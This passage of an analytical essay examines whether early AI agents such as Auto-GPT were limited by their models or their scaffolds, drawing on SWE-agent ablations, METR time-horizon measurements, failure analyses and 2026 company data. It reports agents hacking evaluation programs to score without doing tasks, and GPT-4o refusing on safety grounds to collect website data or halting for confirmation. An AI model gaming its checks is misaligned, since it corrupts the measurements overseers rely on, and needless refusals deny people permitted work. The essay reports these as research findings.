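| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
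| Auto-GPT with Vicuna | 0 | 0 |
| A small model trained for the task, without Auto-GPT | 22.7 | 30.6 |

On ALFWorld, GPT-4 finished 65 chores and GPT-3.5 finished 10, a difference far too large to be chance. On WebShop, GPT-4 made 12 purchases and GPT-3.5 made 6, a difference that could be chance. Vicuna scored zero on both because it couldn't produce replies in the required format, so its scores aren't evidence about its planning. Some of the complaints of spring 2023 probably came from runs on GPT-3.5, so its low scores may reflect what those users saw better than GPT-4's scores do.

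These results favour the critics, but they compare GPT-4 with weaker models, and premise 5 is about a model better than GPT-4.

The same study also contains evidence that the scaffold limited performance. Auto-GPT did poorly until the researchers added one to three worked examples of how to use its commands. When they then had the small trained model suggest five actions at each step, GPT-3.5's WebShop score rose from 12% to 23%, almost what GPT-4 scored without suggestions, and GPT-4's rose to 32%. But the small model had been trained on this task, so its suggestions supplied knowledge of the task as well as structure. On ALFWorld, one suggestion per step raised GPT-4's score by only three points and lowered GPT-3.5's to 3%.

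Another study's results are harder for the critics to explain. GPT-3.5 completed 7.5% of the ALFWorld chores in Auto-GPT, but in Prasad and colleagues' study it completed 43.3% in a plain loop and 71.6% with ADaPT. The two studies used different prompts, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and Yang, Yue and He suspect that GPT-3.5 scored poorly in Auto-GPT because their examples never covered a whole game. Even so, GPT-3.5 with ADaPT did better than GPT-4 in Auto-GPT.

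### GPT-4 with different commands

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, did the reverse. They kept GPT-4 Turbo and changed the commands it could use to fix software. Their starting point was the Linux shell, the text interface through which programmers type commands to a computer. They tested each version on SWE-bench Lite, 300 of the more self-contained issues:

| Software around GPT-4 Turbo | Issues fixed |
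|---|---|
| One answer, using files that a search program picked | 2.67% |
| Shell, without a worked example | 7.33% |
| Shell, with a worked example | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% |
| SWE-agent without its edit command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent accepting edits that contain syntax errors | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent showing whole files | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent without its search commands | 15.7% |
| SWE-agent showing search results one at a time | 12.0% |

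Changing several lines of a file is clumsy in the shell. The agent either rewrites the whole file or uses a terse substitution command, and neither displays the result. SWE-agent's edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the updated file section. If the new code contains a serious error such as wrong indentation, the scaffold discards the edit and returns an error message with an instruction to try again. The agent sees at most 100 lines of a file at once. A search that finds more than 50 matches returns only an instruction to be more specific.

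GPT-4 Turbo did worse with a search command that showed results one at a time, as many text editors do, than with no search command at all. The agent tended to step through every match, whereas a person would stop after finding the right line, and this could use up its budget or its context window. Keeping all past output in the prompt also lowered the score from 18% to 15%, so Auto-GPT's users may have been wrong to assume that more memory would always help.

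On the easier set, letting the model act raised its score from 2.67% to 11%, and better commands added another seven percentage points. On the full set of 2,294 issues, SWE-agent fixed 12.47%, compared with 1.31% when the model gave a single answer. These are large gains for an unchanged model. But GPT-4 Turbo still failed on 82% of the easier set. Its successful runs typically ended after 12 steps and its failures after 21, and Yang, Jimenez and colleagues doubt that a bigger budget would have raised the score much.

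GPT-4 Turbo also had a context window of 128,000 tokens, compared with about 8,000 for the standard GPT-4 of March 2023, which Auto-GPT first used. When the researchers tried the open model Llama 3, they considered its 8,000-token window too small for this kind of work. So part of what SWE-agent achieved was probably impossible in the spring of 2023, however good the commands were.

### Newer models in plain loops

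Premise 5 most needs a comparison of GPT-4 with better models in the same software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, comes closest to providing one. METR ran most of the models in one basic scaffold, which lets the model run Python and shell commands and trims the history to fit the context window. This scaffold has far fewer parts than Auto-GPT.

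In this loop, GPT-4 completed some of the easier tasks. By early 2025, the best models completed about half of all the tasks, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed some that take people more than four hours. The scaffold was the same, so the improvement came from the models. People hired to read the transcripts found that newer models used tools better, reasoned better and adapted to their mistakes instead of repeating them.

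Scores on GAIA have also risen. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models in two scaffolds on 165 of its questions. Claude Opus 4 got 64.8% right in one scaffold, with a high reasoning setting, and 57.6% in the other. The small model o4-mini got 58.2% in its better scaffold, with a lower reasoning setting, and 55.8% in the other, with a higher one. These models' scores thus differed by about two to seven points between scaffolds, while GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins had scored some 50 points lower. The comparison over time is loose, though, because scaffolds have also improved since 2023, and the answers have been public since then, so newer models could have seen them in training.

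Even in 2026, using software to enforce a plan can still work better than a plain loop. Oota and colleagues nearly doubled a recent model's score on ALFWorld this way, but gained much less on real software faults.

### Sorting failed runs by cause

Success rates don't reveal why runs fail. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2024, and gave each run one label:

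| What went wrong | GPT-4 Turbo | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up early, or submitting an answer without checking it | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Poor planning and faulty reasoning, which critics blamed most, account for 10 of GPT-4 Turbo's 31 failures. Another 20 came from repeating failed actions or stopping too soon, so premise 4 explains more of the failures than premise 2. Repetition fell from 12 failures with GPT-4 Turbo to 2 with o1, a drop large enough to be real despite the small samples. The planning and reasoning rows are harder to interpret because they count failures, not attempts. o1 completed more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder, and it might have planned much better than GPT-4 Turbo and still produced these numbers.

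Every label except "other" describes something the model did. If a tool returned an unhelpful error message and GPT-4 Turbo ran the same command five more times, the run would count as repetition, even if a clearer message would have prevented the repeats. The table therefore can't show how many failures a better scaffold would have avoided.

SWE-agent's failures are more informative because the researchers had already improved the commands. They used GPT-4o to sort 248 failed runs, and its labels matched their own on 87% of a sample they checked by hand. In 52.0% of the failures, the agent's fix was wrong or too narrow, which is hard to attribute to the commands. Another 23.4% were series of failed edits. Agents trying to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed attempt. That resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues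 measured, although difficult edits would produce the same pattern.

Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *A Closer Look at Why They Fail When Completing Tasks*, varied both the scaffold and the model on the same 34 tasks, which involved collecting data from websites, analysing data and handling files. They combined three ready-made scaffolds with GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. Of 204 runs, 104 failed. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

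| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| MetaGPT | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| AutoGen | 38.2 | 50.0 |

Neither the scaffold nor the model made much difference. Changing either one shifted results by at most about 12 points, or four tasks. The smaller model did at least slightly better in every scaffold. Some of GPT-4o's failures had little to do with its ability to reason. In the logs, it sometimes wrote a valid plan and then halted, either because it asked for confirmation when no user was present or because it refused to collect data from a website on safety grounds.

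### Why one failed run can have several causes

Lu, Li and Huo list 19 causes of failure, grouped by whether the run went wrong in planning, execution or the final response. All three read the logs separately, then agreed on the list. They didn't publish a count for each cause, and one of their examples suggests why such counts would be hard to interpret.

An agent had to find a value in a table. Its request for a column failed because the column's real name contained an extra space. It then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty result, and did not correct itself before reaching the limit on rounds. The researchers use this run to illustrate "maximum rounds exceeded", which describes how the run ended but not why. Several changes could have prevented the failure: a tidier table, an error message that listed the real column names, a scaffold that printed them at the start, or a model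 that printed them itself. Someone who studies models will tend to pick the last of these, and a software developer one of the others. It is also unclear whether the model or the software was the limit for Dan Chen's agent, which could not open a tweet.

Averages over many runs don't remove the difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without the instruction to stop at impossible tasks. These are their overall success rates on WebArena, in percent:

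| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.75 | 6.16 |
| GPT-4 | 11.70 | 14.41 |

Suppose a developer switches from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and removes the instruction from the prompt, for a total gain of 5.66 points. If the developer switches models first, the switch adds 2.95 points and removing the instruction adds another 2.71. If the developer removes the instruction first, the score falls by 2.59 points, and switching models then adds 8.25. The gain credited to the model is therefore nearly three times as large when the model is changed second.

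The two models needed different prompts. Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 rarely recognised an impossible task and did no better on the possible ones. GPT-4 completed about one and a half times as many possible tasks without it, because the instruction had led it to abandon some that it could do.

### The model, the scaffold and their fit

The best evidence that the model was the limit is that the later models METR tested did far more than GPT-4 in the same plain loop. Even with the best software tried in these studies, GPT-4 did much worse than people. It reached 15% on GAIA with a person choosing its tools, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 18% on the easier SWE-bench issues. When GPT-4 Turbo had good commands, about half of its remaining failures were wrong fixes.

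The evidence against Auto-GPT itself is also strong. GPT-4 answered more of GAIA's Level 2 questions without it, and GPT-3.5 performed much better with other scaffolds. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduces a rival framework, reports trouble getting Auto-GPT to follow the test rules on a set of small browser tasks, and attributes this to Auto-GPT's limited extensibility. AutoGen's developers had their own framework to promote, but their complaint is consistent with the independent results.

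The two cases are more compatible than they seem. Auto-GPT performed below what GPT-4 could do, so a better scaffold would have helped immediately in 2023. On household chores, that might have been enough. On GAIA or real software faults, it would have raised GPT-4's success rate from almost zero to perhaps one in six, and further gains required better models. Xiao named both factors, and he was probably right to rank reasoning first on these harder tasks.

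A third view is that neither the model nor the scaffold can be judged alone, because performance depends on how well they suit each other. When the models had to answer in one go, Claude 3 Opus fixed 4.33% of the SWE-bench Lite issues and GPT-4 Turbo fixed 2.67%. In SWE-agent, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues had developed using GPT-4 Turbo, Claude fixed 13% and GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18%. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues likewise had to give o1 a slightly different scaffold, because it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in the one that suited the other models.

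*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats special commands for agents as a temporary fix for software designed for people, and proposes redesigning the software so that machines can call it directly. That might well have helped Auto-GPT, which had to get its information from web pages made for human readers. But the newer models METR tested did well with an ordinary shell, the same interface that had held GPT-4 Turbo back. Better models seem to need less tailoring of the software, which suggests that part of the limit was the model itself.

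### Which comparisons can still be repeated

A proper test of premise 5 would run the March 2023 GPT-4 and a newer model on the same tasks, in both the original Auto-GPT and a good modern scaffold. Most researchers can no longer run the GPT-4 half of this test or repeat the later experiments on GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 26 March 2026 for both the original GPT-4 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was used for SWE-agent's main results and METR's 31 failed runs. The *Deprecation notice* also covered the remaining GPT-4 Turbo model, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo is now on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown.

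There may be an exception, because OpenAI tells developers they can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. It does not specify which models qualify, and the arrangement would presumably be expensive.

The half with newer models can still be tested. Auto-GPT's code is public, and Mialon and colleagues recorded exactly which version they used. Someone could run a current model in that version, probably after some repairs to the way it calls the model, and compare the result with GPT-4's 14.4% and 0.4% on the first two levels of GAIA. A few questions might need replacing because the web pages they depend on may have changed since 2023. Researchers who want to repeat the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini have until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI will shut down both models.

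## How long a task agents can complete

Few researchers can still run GPT-4, but METR tested the March 2023 version on METR's own tasks before OpenAI withdrew it. METR's time horizon is therefore one of the few measures that covers both the model Richards built Auto-GPT for and the models of late 2026. GPT-4's time horizon is about three and a half minutes, and GPT-6 Astra's is about a work week. Both figures are easy to misread, and agents do much worse on the work that people at OpenAI and Google actually give them.

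### From human times to a curve

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, so it is really a measure of difficulty. METR finds the horizon as follows:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent.
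2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores them. People review any run that looks like cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the prediction is 50% or 80%.

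Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the agent's chance of success. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. METR estimates α and β separately for each agent, and β determines how far the odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

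GPT-5's two horizons at its release, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, are enough to recover its curve. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes about 2.45 doublings, and over that distance the odds fall from 4 to 1. Each doubling therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.57, which gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
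| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of a little over two hours fails a third of the tasks that take a person one hour and completes a quarter of those that take a full working day. These rates are averages over many tasks, but GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most individual tasks near its horizon.

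The logistic curve doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, uses the curve for convenience and not as an account of how reasoning degrades. An exponential curve, which Ord's half-life model predicts, ranked the models in much the same order. So we can't tell from the drop in success on longer tasks whether small errors accumulated or those tasks contained harder steps.

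### What the horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent can run all night, as some copies of Auto-GPT did, and still have a horizon of a few minutes.

A time horizon doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent could take over. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, because they know nothing about the project beforehand. An experienced employee might finish the same task much sooner. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing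 results that no program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split them up. By that rule, finding the founding years of ten museums is mostly a short task repeated ten times. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, much like the search for the calendar fault. The time horizon therefore measures work that is hard to divide in advance, so it is quite relevant to the argument about Auto-GPT.

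### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, gives figures for GPT-4 and several later models on the same set of 228 tasks. The last row of the table comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
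| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about four minutes, such as looking up a fact on Google. The jobs that early users gave Auto-GPT, such as a three-page website or a market study of waterproof shoes, would take most people hours.

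GPT-5's horizon is 3.6 hours here and 2 hours 17 minutes in the worked example because METR changed its tasks. The earlier suite had 170 tasks, and METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 at the same time. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting, so the January figures may have shifted again.

These revisions also affect the trend. METR originally found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or slightly more than tripled each year. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one. The new figure means almost sevenfold growth per year. Progress looked faster partly because the revisions lowered the starting point, GPT-4's estimated horizon. METR accepts that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the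 suite.

### Why the figures became unreliable above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and METR needs a good number of failed tasks to find it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the other 26 times were estimates. Once a model could do most of the long tasks, its horizon depended on a handful of failures on tasks of mostly estimated length.

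METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. The interval for Opus 4.6 is therefore wide, with an upper end more than 12 times its lower end. If frontier horizons double every 3.6 months, they take about 13 months to grow that much. Cotra wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

Some agents caused a separate problem by cheating, which means getting the score on a test without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks their work. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers the months up to June, describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. Because of such cheating, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June produced no robust time horizon.

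If METR counts every cheat as a failure, it may underestimate an agent, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 57% if METR leaves them out and 70% if METR counts them as successes. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the difference between 40% and 70% corresponds to a more than fourfold difference in task length.

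### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new suite with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

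If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown nearly 700-fold since GPT-4. That is about nine and a half doublings in three and a half years, or one every four and a half months. The calculation compares two different task suites, but the result is close to the doubling time of 131 days that METR found in January. As with the old suite, it is uncertain how long the new suite's tasks take humans. Most of the times are estimates, since few experts will spend a week or more on a task so that METR can time them.

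METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this task, however. METR rated the designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though evidently it still did not want to use them. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

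One likely reason for the weaker results is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it needs a way to judge success. A program can run code or check a mathematical answer within seconds, but a researcher who picks a new direction may not learn for months whether it was a good choice, and colleagues may still disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have.

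METR had seen a similar pattern earlier in the year inside AI companies, where agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as their progress was easy to check. In one test, MirrorCode, an agent recreates a complex program in a different language without seeing the original code, but it can compare its version with the original any number of times. The same agents were much weaker when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an opponent.

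There are only a few judgment tasks, and people have to score them, so they can't yet support a trend line. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study, and especially to quantify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks.

### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

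AI companies have begun to publish data on how well agents do the work their own staff delegate. The first instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether each session had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several groups, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

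OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Many of these probably involved open-ended work, where success is harder to judge. If so, the published rates are somewhat too favourable.

The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, "The jagged frontier" (18 November 2026), reports that agents working without help completed 46% of delegated tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). This gap in success rates is about as large as the one between 25-minute and eight-hour tasks on GPT-5's curve, although the coding tasks may also have been longer.

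The improvement since March is close to METR's trend. The rise from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. That equals almost two doublings of task length in seven or eight months, or one roughly every four months. This estimate assumes that the curve for real work is as steep as GPT-5's, but the slope could well be different.

OpenAI's researchers had roughly even odds of success on tasks of two to four hours, while GPT-6 Astra had roughly even odds on tasks of about 40 hours in METR's tests. METR's figure is 10 to 20 times longer, though OpenAI's researchers probably didn't use Astra for all of their tasks.

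Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure gives a fair picture of how people work with agents at Google, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would have failed if left alone. A programmer may step in because the agent has gone wrong, but also because a one-line instruction is quicker than waiting, or because the programmer has just had a better idea.

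At both companies, a person had usually decided what needed doing before an agent started. OpenAI sorted the text that its researchers' agents produced into types of work, and very little of it was high-level planning. That may be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. These success rates are for tasks that someone had already broken down to a manageable size, whereas Auto-GPT's users left that step to GPT-4.

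### Naam's case against the charts

The day after METR's update, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argued that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what agents can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google's models and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times higher for Google's models and 33 times higher for OpenAI's. Those from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that forecasts very rapid progress, were more than 100 times higher for both.

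Naam also argued that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. He blamed the gap on the way people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong, so designers choose clear-cut tasks and leave out messy ones, even within computer science. He did not accuse METR of hiding this, and he credited it with working on the problem.

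METR would agree with much of this. It describes its own tasks as much cleaner than real work, and it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The disagreement is mostly about how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

The first of three replies that Naam's addendum addresses is that he may have chosen the wrong measure. METR had no reliable horizons for the newest models when he made his comparison, so he used estimates that others had extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. An error in converting ECI scores to hours would carry over into his ratios. The objection has some force, but the gap does not depend on ECI alone, because OpenAI's 46% at two to four hours is also far below METR's own figure for Astra.

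The second reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic in November 2026, but the published version is heavily redacted. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than on METR's tests.

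The third reply, that some of the tasks in the companies' data were impossible, could make a large difference to the measured horizon. Researchers ask agents to fix things that can't be fixed, or to make a wrong idea work. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to complete about 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, that lowers the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, without any change in the agent. The 50% horizon falls by only about a third.

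If about 19% of the tasks were impossible, that alone would produce the 33-fold gap on this curve. At 20%, even a perfect agent would only just reach an 80% success rate. These numbers are illustrative, since newer models may have differently shaped curves. But they suggest that an 80% horizon is an unreliable way to compare real work with a benchmark whose tasks people have mostly shown to be doable. The 50% comparison is safer and still leaves a 10- to 20-fold gap.

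### The statistical reanalyses

Two reanalyses of METR's data appeared in the autumn of 2026. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. On tasks not used to fit it, their method's estimated scores were better than the standard method's on all 12 of their measures.

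The new curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

GPT-4's horizon is especially uncertain because it falls in this flat stretch. If a model's success rate barely changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, a slight difference in its results can move the 50% point a long way. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some models in this range fell outside METR's confidence intervals. The flat stretch also fits poorly with Ord's half-life model, under which a half-hour task would be far harder than a two-minute one. Something other than length must have determined which of these tasks GPT-4-era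 models could do.

They also found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. If the standard curve were right and the attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. GPT-5's split between tasks it always completed and tasks it never completed was therefore fairly typical.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They assumed that METR's tasks represent real work, which Naam disputes, so their analysis can't settle his argument. They also warned that the pattern might not hold for longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, the curve could become flat again or much steeper, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect either change.

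In the other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out that METR treats each human completion time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. METR also ignores failed attempts, so if two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after five, it would record two hours, although the typical person needs longer.

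Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would be wrong too.

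The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single time horizon. A two- or threefold error in the human completion times is also much too small to explain the gap between the benchmark and real work.

### Reasoning, context or unclear goals

Part of the gap may come from measuring task length differently. METR times newcomers to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own researchers, who know the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors a day or longer. METR would then count it as a much longer task, and agents fail more often on longer tasks. The agent also starts each task as a newcomer, so it may spend much of its effort finding out things that the researcher could have told it in a sentence. This lack of context would hinder even a person with excellent reasoning.

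Interventions are harder to interpret, because a researcher who steps in during a six-hour task may be correcting a mistake, adding a fact missing from the request, or changing the goal after seeing the first results. Only the first clearly indicates a failure of reasoning. In the third case, nobody could have done the task correctly from the original request, because the researcher did not yet know what the result should be.

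The 75% failure rate on inference code is high for models that solve research-level mathematics problems, and it is the best evidence that reasoning still limits agents on real work. Unclear goals are a less convincing explanation here because one can usually test whether such code runs correctly and fast enough, although an agent may still not know enough about the company's systems.

There is less evidence that agents can't divide up a large job. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues thought that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps. By mid-2026, agents were rebuilding programs that would take people weeks, which requires dividing the work into many parts and keeping track of them. They do this best when the goal is exact and they can check each part against the original.

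A model can easily divide METR's evaluation-design task into sensible steps, such as choosing an ability to measure, writing some tasks and deciding how to score them. It can complete all of these steps smoothly and still produce an evaluation that METR has no use for. One could call this poor judgment, or poor decomposition, since the plan lacks a step for finding out what METR needs. A person could explain those needs in a short conversation, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model would do badly once it knew them.

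Companies could learn more about these causes by recording why people step in. If people mostly supply missing facts, better access to a company's documents and conversations would help agents more than better reasoning. If they mostly correct mistakes, what critics said about GPT-4's failures would still apply to its successors, though on much longer tasks.
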